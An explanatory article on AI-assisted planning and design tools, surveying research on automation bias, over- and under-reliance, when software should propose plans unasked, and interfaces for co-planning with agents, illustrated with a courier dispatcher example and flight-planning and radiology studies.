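# AI-assisted planning and design tools: how their interfaces change decisions, and how to limit over-reliance

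## What AI planning tools do and what over-reliance means

AI-assisted planning and design tools are programs that help people decide what to do. They work out delivery routes, draft holiday itineraries, schedule building work and break a programming job into steps. Some only calculate, while others make a computed recommendation, meaning a plan, option or ranking that a person may accept, change or reject. These recommendations are often good, and sometimes better than anything the user would have thought of, which is the reason to build the tools. But the tools are also hard to use well, because a long run of good plans gives people little reason to look closely at the next one.

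A dispatcher at a small courier firm has a van out with twelve parcels still to deliver when the police close a bridge on its route. One parcel holds medicine for a pharmacy that shuts at three. The dispatcher needs a new order of stops and has routing software to help.

### Four jobs for the software

In its most modest role, the software only works out the consequences of a person's plan. For example, when a delivery dispatcher drags the stops into a new order, the program shows when the van will reach each one and how much fuel it will use. The dispatcher still comes up with every idea and judges whether a late parcel matters.

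A search tool instead starts from limits that the user sets. The dispatcher asks for a route that reaches the pharmacy before three and avoids toll roads, and the program finds the shortest one. The dispatcher still decides what counts as acceptable, but no longer draws up the list of candidates. Because the limits exclude toll roads, the dispatcher never sees a route that would save an hour for two pounds in tolls.

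A tool that recommends detects the closure without being asked, applies default limits that its designers chose, and displays a new route. The dispatcher decides whether to take the route, but the designers have already decided what it should achieve, unless the dispatcher thinks to revisit that decision.

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) built these three jobs into three versions of one system and gave each version to ten airline pilots. In the simplest version, pilots clicked a path across a weather map and the computer filled in fuel, arrival times and recommended altitudes. The second version added a search. Pilots set a destination and the most turbulence and rain they would accept, and the computer returned the shortest route within those limits. The third version kept both tools and suggested a detour,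 without being asked, as soon as it detected a problem with the original route. By default, it searched for a route to the planned destination with no turbulence or rain.

The remaining job is to carry out the plan. Software that does this over several steps, using other programs and with little human input, is called an agent. In the courier office, it would send the new stops to the driver, text the twelve customers and warn the pharmacy. How much the dispatcher still decides depends on the agent's design. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles for the user. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, shares out the work and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback and preferences but may be unable to take control. An approver consents or refuses, and an observer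 watches. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose the user's role, and that the agent's capability does not dictate it. For example, an agent that could text all the customers at once can still show the dispatcher the messages first. As users move closer to the observer role, they supervise work they no longer practise, which is one of the problems that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation".

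Many current products combine the four jobs. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a weekend in Lisbon gets search results, guesses about the person's limits and a recommendation in one reply, and perhaps an offer to book the trip.

### Acting on bad advice, and missing what the software missed

Suppose a dispatcher's routing software has an outdated map and recommends a street that the city has closed to vans. The city's notice is in the dispatcher's inbox. A dispatcher who sends the van that way makes a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the computer recommended it. Now suppose the software fails to register a bridge closure. The radio on the desk reports it, but no alert appears on screen and the dispatcher leaves the van on course. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the computer did not point it out. Both errors result from automation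 bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over contrary evidence that is available. If the dispatcher had no notice or radio report, the same mistakes would not show automation bias.

Both errors appeared in an experiment that psychologist Linda Skitka reported in *Automation*, a 1990s study for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had a simple monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid did not announce six of the hundred events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

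Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. A tool can be worth having even if it causes errors that nobody would make without it, depending on how much harm those errors do. Missing a gauge in a laboratory does little harm, but leaving a pharmacy without its medicine may do more.

Over-reliance means accepting computed recommendations that are wrong. It covers slightly more than commission errors caused by automation bias, since a person can accept a wrong plan when no contrary evidence was available. It excludes omission errors, where there was no recommendation to accept. Under-reliance means rejecting recommendations that are right, as when the dispatcher distrusts a sound detour, improvises, and reaches the pharmacy at ten past three. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and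 rejecting wrong ones.

That last definition is stricter than it looks, because a person who agrees with an accurate system every time will get good results without judging anything, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. If nine in ten of the software's routes are sound, a dispatcher who accepts them all is right nine times in ten without showing any ability to spot the bad ones. Agreement can also mislead when the dispatcher had already made the same choice. If they meant to take the ring road before the software proposed it, nobody can tell whether the software had any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that experiments can reveal reliance only where the person's first decision differs from the advice. Researchers therefore often record a first decision before they reveal the advice,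 and calculate reliance from what changes.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Many studies ask people how much they trust the software. This is easier than observing what they do with it, but the answers poorly predict their behavior.

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, and most later work uses this distinction. They define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it, and they treat reliance as behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. A dispatcher may trust a routing tool completely but not use it because typing in a road closure takes longer than phoning the driver. Another may have little trust in the tool but follow it because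 four calls are waiting.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that trust should be specific to the functions that warrant it. The dispatcher might have good reason to believe the software's driving times but not its list of shop opening hours. Their examples of failure include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. At the other extreme, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

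People may follow a tool's advice more or less than their stated trust in it would suggest. Skitka's students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found the opposite with a current model. Their participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by almost a full standard deviation. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Because there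 is no correct donation, the experiment can measure influence but not over-reliance. The chatbot and the human advisers also suggested almost the same amounts when they suggested any, which may be why their advice had similar effects. Even so, a firm that had surveyed these users about trust would have expected the chatbot to affect donations more than the human advisers did, and the experiment did not find that difference.

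### Why people accept wrong recommendations

Researchers have proposed several causes, and in a busy office they act together.

Checking takes effort, and people avoid effort that seems unnecessary. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) link automation bias to this general habit of saving mental effort. They also report that people are more likely to trust a system unduly when its work is harder to verify. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that when a task demands more attention than a person can give, the person may fall back on the model's output without checking it. On this view, a dispatcher has an understandable reason to approve a twelve-stop route unchecked, because checking the opening hours at each address takes a while and the route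 is probably fine.

Another possible cause is anchoring, in which the first figure or option people see influences their later judgement. Once the software's detour is on the map, the dispatcher tends to assess other routes as departures from it. Designers experience something similar, called design fixation, when an early example shapes everything they draw afterwards. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researched consumer products. Those with a search tool based on a language model tended to accept the first answer they got, even on hard tasks where the tool's accuracy was low. Either anchoring or a wish to save effort could explain this result, and the remedy may depend on which it is. Skitka distinguished people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and discount it. Putting the city's street notice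 next to the route would help a dispatcher who never looks at the notice, but would do much less for one who has read it and believes the software anyway.

Time pressure makes both worse. Romeo and Conti describe how people under heavy load shift their attention to the tasks they must do by hand and stop monitoring the automated part. The load seems to matter more than the number of tasks, since automation bias also appears when people have only one task.

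People also check a tool less when it has a good record. If the router has been right all month, trusting it today is reasonable, but people generalise loosely from such a record. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively, rates chosen for contrast rather than to describe current models. Before each answer, participants chose whether to hand over the task. Afterwards they saw the correct solution and estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next one right.

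Participants carried their beliefs about the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task rating the assistant ten points higher began the next, unrelated task rating it about three points higher. Some carryover is reasonable, because success at one task is weak evidence of a system's general quality, but here success at one task was no guide to accuracy on the next. Within a task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should shift a belief, given how firmly the person held it. If the rule called for a drop from 80% to 70% after an error, a typical participant would have gone to about 75%. These beliefs affected how often people handed over the task. They did so more often when they thought the assistant was more accurate, and less often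 when they were confident in their own ability. A dispatcher whose chatbot writes excellent emails may well expect too much of its routes and be slow to lower that expectation.

### Why people reject right ones

Slow updating is hard to reconcile with the well-known finding that people who see an algorithm make a mistake may abandon it, even when it outperforms human judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion in 2015. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) discusses it alongside later work by Logg and colleagues, who found algorithm appreciation, a preference for the computer's advice, in other settings. Neither is a fixed human trait. The ratings that Maier and colleagues collected show no sign of a general dislike of advice from machines.

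Under-reliance still occurs, and in some recent experiments it is the larger problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help. They missed 3.9% of the chances for the AI to correct them, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. Both rates are low, but the rate of missed corrections rose to 64.5% when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, so people who ignore good advice may be relying on bad advice that matches their own view. Teams that were good at the questions were not always good at using the help, as one strong team relied on the AI too little and one weak team too much.

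Under-reliance does more harm as the tool gets better. Suppose routing software is right 95 times in 100, and a dispatcher rejects one route in ten at random. The dispatcher will reject, on average, nineteen good routes for every bad one. Rejecting routes helps only when it is selective, as when the dispatcher knows that Thursday is market day and the software has no record of it.

### Why a plan is harder to judge than an answer

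Most of these experiments used questions with one right answer. Plans rarely have that form, partly because they have many parts. If each of the van's twelve stops has a 98% chance of being correctly placed and timed, and errors are independent, the whole plan has only a 78% chance of being correct. A reader who checks three stops and finds them correct has learned little about the other nine. Faults also differ in how visible they are. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested plans made with GPT-4o for writing tasks, distinguishes incorrect steps from needless and missing ones. A missing step, such as a call the agent should have made to the pharmacy, is harder to notice than an incorrect one because it doesn't appear on the screen.

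Plans also rest on unstated assumptions. The flight-planning computer of Layton and colleagues treated weather forecasts as fact. In one of the four test cases, this led it to suggest a poor route that looked clear of storms on the map. To see the flaw, a pilot had to consider that storms stray from their forecast paths, which the display did not show. Similarly, the dispatcher's plan might include a driving time that assumes normal traffic on a day when a closed bridge has sent everybody else onto the same detour.

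It can also be hard to say which plan is right. A flight plan has to balance safety, fuel, punctuality and comfort, and in three of the four cases there were very many plausible paths. The dispatcher could defend a route that puts the pharmacy first and annoys two other customers, or one that makes everybody slightly late. Whether either is wrong depends on what one prioritizes. When Biswas and colleagues included travel planning, they had to construct the correct itineraries by hand so that each problem had a single verifiable solution. That let them measure reliance, but it removed the competing defensible answers that help make real itineraries hard to assess. Ibrahim and colleagues see the same difficulty in language models generally, whose output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

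Finally, feedback on plans is late and incomplete. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues saw the correct solution after every round, but the dispatcher finds out only in the evening that the van was forty minutes behind, and never finds out how the other routes would have gone. The outcome also depends on luck, such as light traffic or a puncture, so a poor plan can succeed and a good one can fail. The past success on which people base their trust is therefore less informative for plans than for answers, and a dispatcher can use a mediocre router for months without seeing clear evidence that it is mediocre.

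## When the tool should put forward its own plan

Routing software can evaluate the dispatcher's own route, search for one on request, or propose a detour unasked. The dispatcher makes the final decision in all three designs, but the design can influence it. People who see the computer's plan first tend to look at different information and compare fewer alternatives, and they sometimes settle on a better or worse plan than they would have made alone.

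### Thirty pilots and four storms

The flight-planning experiment by Layton and colleagues compared these three designs. The 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning one version of the system, then rerouted four flights around bad weather while thinking aloud. The software was a route-search program on an early-1990s Macintosh, far simpler than a current AI system, so its particular mistakes matter less today than how the pilots responded to them.

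The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route, or one in the same direction.

| Flight | What the computer favoured | Sketching only | Search on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: Portland to Northbrook | A good northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: Oakland to Joliet | The faster, northern side of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: Cheyenne to San Antonio | A poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
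| Case 4: Albuquerque to New Orleans | A defensible northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 1, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Nearly everyone who had the search tool took the computer's route, a reasonable one that turned towards the destination close to the storm's forecast edge. Six of the ten pilots who could only sketch stayed further north, which was also reasonable, and their comments showed that they were leaving room in case the storm moved.

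The difference came from drawing the route. Pilots who sketched had to choose it one leg at a time, and they had to zoom in on the map to choose the leg at the corner of the storm. That showed them how close the shorter path ran to the bad weather, which prompted them to ask what would happen if the forecast were wrong. All but two of the other 20 pilots looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed clear of the storm. They had the same weather data and could have zoomed in, but their task didn't require it. The sketchers also explored more, with four of the ten drawing full routes both north and south of the storm, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

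Layton and colleagues admit that they had not foreseen this. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not noticed that the prediction applied to Case 1. They concluded that a general worry about over-reliance is of little use to a design team, and that the team has to work through particular scenarios and then watch people use the system.

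Case 2 shows what the computer's search can add. Pilots could pass the storm on either side. The storm's southern part looked smaller on the map, but the southern route had strong headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketchers never opened the wind display. The computer's search returned a northern route, so the pilots who used it avoided the headwinds whether or not they had checked the wind display.

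Sketching had other drawbacks. In Case 1, two sketchers left the original route at a less efficient point than the one the computer found. In Case 3, one pilot's detour around the entire storm used 24% more fuel than a sensible western route. Two other pilots each made six attempts before choosing a route, which may take too long for a pilot with other work to do.

The last case involved a single storm near Dallas. Going south took three more minutes and about 2% more fuel, but going north broke the pilots' usual rule of passing storms on the upwind side. Ten of the 30 pilots thought the extra safety of going south was worth it, and the differences between the three versions were small enough to be chance. Experienced pilots disagreed and nobody could show that either side was wrong, which Layton and colleagues took as a reason to let people build their own alternatives even when the computer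 offers one.

### How careful pilots accepted a poor route

Case 3 tested what happens when the computer is wrong. Thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. With its default limits of no turbulence and no rain, the program routed the aircraft east through a gap between two severe storms. It treated the forecast as certain, so it did not account for the chance that the gap would close, although summer storms in Texas are notorious for growing quickly.

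A better route ran to the west, through some light turbulence and rain, and the program would find it if a pilot relaxed the limits to allow both. The strictest limits therefore produced the more dangerous plan. This also explains why the poor route tempted pilots who had to ask for a search, since some of them asked for no turbulence and no rain.

One of the ten sketchers chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could request a search and four of the ten who saw it automatically. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four people with one. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives about a 30% chance of a gap at least that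 large if the design made no difference.

The think-aloud records are better evidence than the counts, and they show pilots considering alternatives rather than accepting the suggestion blindly. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those with search on request. Several went wrong in the same way. They noted the eastern suggestion, produced a western route to compare with it, and opened the turbulence display. It showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the western route, and they rejected the route on that criterion alone. They had no third candidate in mind and went back to the computer's route without ever asking whether the storms around it might move. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

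Accepting that route fits the definition of over-reliance, but Layton and colleagues consider the label too shallow to guide a design. It implies that the pilots were lazy or trusted the computer too much, and that the remedy is a warning to think harder. These pilots had already thought quite hard. They needed something that made them compare both routes on the same criteria, including what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the person has to look at the data to choose between them, though they add that people might fixate on those two routes and miss a better third. The computer could also warn when a route passes close to a developing storm, or avoid proposing such a route.

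Making people do the work also doesn't guarantee a good plan. The only sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion. At each point he picked the next leg that looked furthest from the nearby storms, and by making these sensible local choices he ended up in the gap. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and amend flights from the ground and might be expected to resist a bad suggestion better than pilots do. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) drew on both groups and reached the same conclusion as the study of pilots. A recommendation that arrives early in a person's own evaluation can change how they assess the situation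 and compare alternatives, and a poor one can strongly push them towards a poor decision. Because this conclusion covers all 57 people together, it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show whether dispatchers were more or less susceptible than pilots.

The "brittleness" in the 1997 title means failure in situations the software does not handle properly. Smith traces it to several sources, including scenarios designers did not anticipate and simplifications they made on purpose to save time or money. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. The people in these experiments did have the final decision, but the computer's suggestion had already affected the thinking that was supposed to catch its mistakes.

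### Judging first and seeing the advice second

If an early suggestion distorts judgement, a designer could hold it back until the person has made a decision. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an image classifier built from eight neural networks. Eleven saw the classifier's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis.

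People who saw the classifier's output immediately ended up agreeing with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who made their own judgment first. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so both figures are bound to be high. When the classifier marked a finding as present, the gap was wider, at 71% versus 65%.

The clearest sign of anchoring came from an arbitrary cut-off. The classifier gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle appeared next to any finding that scored 60% or more, although the X-ray evidence for a score of 58% is much like the evidence for 62%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 48% of the findings that scored just above the cut-off and only 20% of those just below it. Those who made their own judgment first reported 40% and 25%. The triangle affected both groups, but the first group more. This difference between the groups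 came mostly from non-urgent findings, since both groups reported critical findings almost equally often when the classifier marked them.

Judging first did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. The classifier was right on 94% of findings, the radiologists who saw its output immediately on 91%, and those who judged first on 90%. On the findings where experts usually agree, and where the correct answer is therefore most certain, seeing the output first raised accuracy by about two percentage points when the classifier was right and lowered it by about four when it was wrong. If those differences are real and all errors matter equally, showing the output first is better whenever the classifier is right more than two-thirds of the time. With so few radiologists, the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

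When the advice was held back, people hardly used it, which designers may not expect. The eight radiologists who judged first made 10,560 provisional judgements and changed 70 of them. They revised only about 5% of the judgements that conflicted with the classifier, although it was more accurate than they were. This under-reliance probably has several causes. Reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, and people tend to defend decisions they have already made. These radiologists also rated the classifier as less useful than the other group did, perhaps because its advice mostly arrived after they had made up their minds.

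The extra step did not seem to add time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, which surprised Fogliato and colleagues. One explanation they offer is that people who saw the output immediately spent longer considering it. But individuals took anywhere from just over one minute per image to more than six, so the averages are imprecise and a real delay of half a minute could have gone unnoticed.

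Earlier experiments with members of the public had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues recount that Green and Chen found predictions improved marginally when people made a first judgement themselves, while an earlier study by Fogliato's group found no difference. Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first. Requiring this is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes people think for themselves before they can accept advice. Other features of this kind have slowed people down.

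Recording an answer before seeing the software's probably adds more time for plans than for X-rays. A radiologist has to examine the image anyway, so recording a provisional diagnosis adds only a few clicks. A dispatcher who must put twelve stops in order before seeing the software's route has to do the whole job twice, and may then be as reluctant to give up the result as the radiologists were. Asking for a smaller commitment might keep much of the benefit. The software could ask which delivery must not be late, or which side of the river to try first, and only then show a route. This would need testing, but Case 1 gives some reason to expect it to work, since one close look at the right part of the map was enough to make the pilots question the forecast.

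### Sharing the initiative

Many tools let the person and the software take turns. Designers call this mixed initiative, and the best-known account is a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Horvitz illustrated his principles with LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated whether the user might want to add a meeting to the calendar. It could do nothing, ask the user, or fill in the appointment itself.

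Horvitz based the choice on the probability *p* that the user wants help, the benefit *B* of giving it when they do, and the harm *H* of giving it when they don't. Acting is better than staying silent when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). If a welcome calendar entry saves four minutes and an unwanted one wastes one minute, the program should act when *p* is above 20%. Asking first does less harm than a wrong action but still interrupts, so it suits probabilities too high for staying silent and too low for acting. Horvitz also recommended that the program wait until the user can spare attention, do less when it is unsure, and be easy to call up or dismiss. LookOut, for example, waited longer before offering help with a long message because the user was probably still reading it.

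An unwanted calendar entry is a nuisance that the user can see and delete, but a bad plan that looks plausible is more dangerous because the user may want it. When software proposes plans, Horvitz's calculation should also include the harm done when people accept a bad suggestion they would otherwise have avoided.

When the rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* began work on Mars in 2004, NASA's planners shared the daily planning with a software tool called MAPGEN. Scientists asked for more observations than a rover had the time and power to make, and the planners had to turn these requests into a safe plan for the next Martian day. MAPGEN could build a whole plan automatically or fit in only the activities that a planner selected. When someone dragged an activity to a new time, the software moved related activities so that the plan still obeyed the mission's timing rules.

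MAPGEN's users wanted to control how much it did at once. John Bresina and the other NASA researchers who developed it reported that users found a complete automatic plan hard to understand and preferred to add activities in small groups and watch the plan take shape. They wanted activities to stay close to where they had put them unless there was a reason to move them. They also wanted to know why an activity would not fit, which the software explained poorly. These requests make sense given Case 1, because someone who builds a plan in stages meets its difficult points one by one instead of having to search for them in a finished plan. MAPGEN let users work in stages while the computer did the tedious calculation.

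Later NASA work in aviation took a similar approach. *Human Automation Teaming* describes a tool that helped 12 airline pilots in a simulator decide where to divert a flight. The tool explained its recommendations, supported two-way communication with the pilots, and left them to direct the execution. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested a ground station for following flights with and without such features, and found that people preferred having them. That people prefer a tool is a reason to expect them to use it, but weak evidence that they will make better decisions with it. The radiologists who saw the classifier's output immediately also found it more useful, but they were only about one percentage point more accurate.

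### Choosing who goes first

For a rough calculation, suppose that 95 in 100 unrequested detours are good and that each good one saves the dispatcher five minutes. Suppose also that showing a bad detour early makes the dispatcher 30 percentage points more likely to accept it, which is the gap between the automatic and sketching groups in Case 3. That figure comes from 20 pilots and could be far too high or too low. Over 100 road closures, the suggestions would save 475 minutes and cause 1.5 additional bad routes. They would be worth having unless a bad route did more harm than losing about five hours of the dispatcher's time.

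The balance changes quickly with the quality of the software. If only 80 in 100 detours are good, the suggestions save 400 minutes and cause six additional bad routes, so the break-even point drops to just over an hour per bad route. Preventing a late parcel is rarely worth an hour of a dispatcher's time, but preventing a missed delivery of medicine may well be.

This suggests that the software should propose a plan unasked when time is short and its model of the world covers what matters, or when a bad plan would do little harm and be easy to reverse. It should wait for the person to set limits or choose a direction when there is time to think, a bad plan would do serious harm, and the outcome depends on something the model leaves out. In Case 3, the model left out the uncertainty of the forecast. The dispatcher's tool might leave out the traffic that a closed bridge sends onto every other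 road. A current AI model that reads traffic reports and the office inbox will leave out less than a route-search program from 1994, so there is good reason to let it propose plans more often. But a designer should check that the system has the particular facts on which the plan depends, since even an excellent system may have no information about the queue on the ring road.

The hardest case is when time is short, the model is poor and a mistake would be serious. It then helps to separate the alert from the plan. Layton's automatic version displayed the problem and a proposed solution together, but software can report that the bridge has closed without displaying a route. It can then offer two different kinds of detour, each with the assumption that would make it fail if wrong, or a holding action such as phoning the pharmacy to ask whether someone can stay until half past three.

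The same tool could propose detours freely for ordinary parcels and wait for the dispatcher when the van carries medicine. To set that boundary well, a team should record how often the tool's suggestions are bad and how often dispatchers accept the bad ones, because the calculation depends heavily on both rates.

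## Showing a plan so that people can change it

A proposed plan often contains one mistake but is otherwise right. If users can only accept or reject the whole plan, they must either keep the mistake or lose the good parts. Many current tools therefore support co-planning, in which a person and an AI system write and revise a plan together, before or while the software carries it out. How well this works depends partly on how the plan is displayed, because people can only correct the parts they can see and select.

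### Chat text, step lists and plan graphs

Suppose the dispatcher asks an agent to deal with the closed bridge, and it drafts six steps.

| Step | What the agent will do | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the twelve remaining deliveries | Nothing | Delivery list |
| 2 | Look up closed roads | Nothing | Closures |
| 3 | Calculate driving times between stops | Delivery list, closures | Driving times |
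| 4 | Choose the fastest order that reaches the pharmacy before three | Driving times | Route |
| 5 | Write each customer a text with an arrival time | Delivery list, route | Texts |
| 6 | Send the route to the driver and the texts to the customers | Route, texts | Nothing |

A chatbot would probably present the plan as a few paragraphs or bullet points. The dispatcher can ask for any change by typing it, but has to explain which part they mean and then reread the reply to see what changed. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write before editing a program. Most of these plans were single text files that people refined through chat. One interviewee valued detailed plans but described a lot of extra work when the agent failed to apply revisions.

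Felder and colleagues then built a tool that puts a plan's assumptions, stages and tests in separate fields, which users can edit and comment on. Sixteen developers used both this tool and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code or Codex. With separate fields, more of their changes were about what the software should do and how to test it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control, but took longer.

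An editable step list puts each step on its own line, which the dispatcher can reword, move or delete. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source projects most often cover the steps, the files they affect and the tests that will show whether the work succeeded. The paper suggests that a plan without all three probably needs more detail. By that standard, the dispatcher's plan is incomplete because no step confirms that the driver received the new route.

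A plain list doesn't show which steps depend on which. If the dispatcher deletes step 1 because the driver already has the parcels, nothing in the list shows that steps 3 and 5 need its result. A plan graph draws each step as a box, with arrows to the steps that use its result. The dispatcher can see from the arrows that steps 3 and 5 depend on step 1, and that steps 1 and 2 could run at the same time.

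It is less certain whether a graph helps people find mistakes. The closest evidence comes from experiments with worked solutions and explanations. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to check ten solutions each to school maths problems, in a format that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had prepared. Students who read ordinary paragraphs judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 80.6% for text shown one step at a time, 82.5% for simplified program code and 85.6% for a graph. But nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%. How often students found the faulty step is more informative. That rate was also highest with the graph, at 85%, compared with 79% for stepwise text and 66% for paragraphs. All three alternatives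 to paragraphs added colour coding and a summary of the problem, which may explain part of their advantage. The three did not differ reliably in overall accuracy, so most of the gain may come from simply separating the steps.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed 204 people the same GPT-5.4 explanations either as a graph or as text with headings and bullet points. On hard verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, people with the graph were 20 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong explanation. On puzzles about visual patterns, the graph made them 23 points less likely to correct a wrong explanation. Yet people were more satisfied with the text on the hard verbal puzzles and with the graph on the visual ones.

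Wang and colleagues think a graph helps when its arrows match the structure of the problem. If so, a graph would help the dispatcher check whether step 5 has everything it needs. The dispatcher needs a map to judge whether the route in step 4 doubles back across the river.

### Drafting and dividing the work

Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research, uses a step list to direct agents that browse the web, write code and handle files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). If the user's request seems unclear, a lead agent asks a question. It then drafts a plan that gives each step a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the steps directly, comment on them in chat or ask for a new draft, and the software revises the plan in response. The agents don't start work until the user accepts the plan.

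The lead agent then works through the list, repeatedly checking whether the current step is finished and whether the plan still makes sense. If the plan no longer works, the lead agent drafts a new one and asks for approval. The user can pause the work at any time and take over the browser. The software also treats the user as a member of the team, so the lead agent can ask the user to clarify the task or to help once the other agents have failed.

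Cocoa, a document editor for scientists, lets users decide more of the division of labour in advance. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a researcher who highlights a question in her notes. The agent offers several plans, and the one she picks appears in the document as an editable list. Each step has a switch that assigns it to her or to the agent. She assigns the paper searches to the agent and chooses the starting papers herself.

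An edit to one step can break later ones. For example, if the user changes a step so that it produces a list of authors, a later step that takes a list of papers as input no longer works. Cocoa detects this and replaces the later steps. The user can then run the whole plan or one step at a time, and the software stops whenever it reaches a step assigned to her. She can also correct a result before the next step uses it, for instance by deleting irrelevant papers, or rerun an earlier step.

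Some of Cocoa's users wanted to keep replaced steps whose results were still useful. *Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The tool locks each step once the agent has finished it, so a revision can change only the steps still to come. The revision may cover one step, a short run of steps or all the remaining steps. The tool shows the current and proposed plans side by side, and the user decides whether to switch.

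### What designers expected and what they measured

Mozannar and colleagues expected co-planning to expose misunderstandings before the agent spends an hour on the wrong task, and to let people add what they know, such as which website sells the right laptop charger. They also thought that people might plan better than the agent in some fields, and that they might need to watch the agent less closely after agreeing on a plan.

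Their main measurement doesn't isolate any of these. They ran Magentic-UI with GPT-4o on 162 questions that required web searches, files or code, and used a second AI model to play the user. The system completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, and 51.9% with one that had background information about each task. But besides commenting on plans, the simulated users helped when the agent got stuck and supplied an answer when it had none, which the better-informed one did in 18% of tasks. The result shows that a knowledgeable helper improves a weak agent, but not how much of the improvement came from commenting on plans.

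Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences, which supports the idea that people know things the agent does not. Three were disappointed when the agent ignored their changes, and five found the plans wordy or the steps overloaded. One admitted to being lenient with the plans because the system was new to them and they didn't clearly understand how it worked. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether being able to edit the plan improved people's results.

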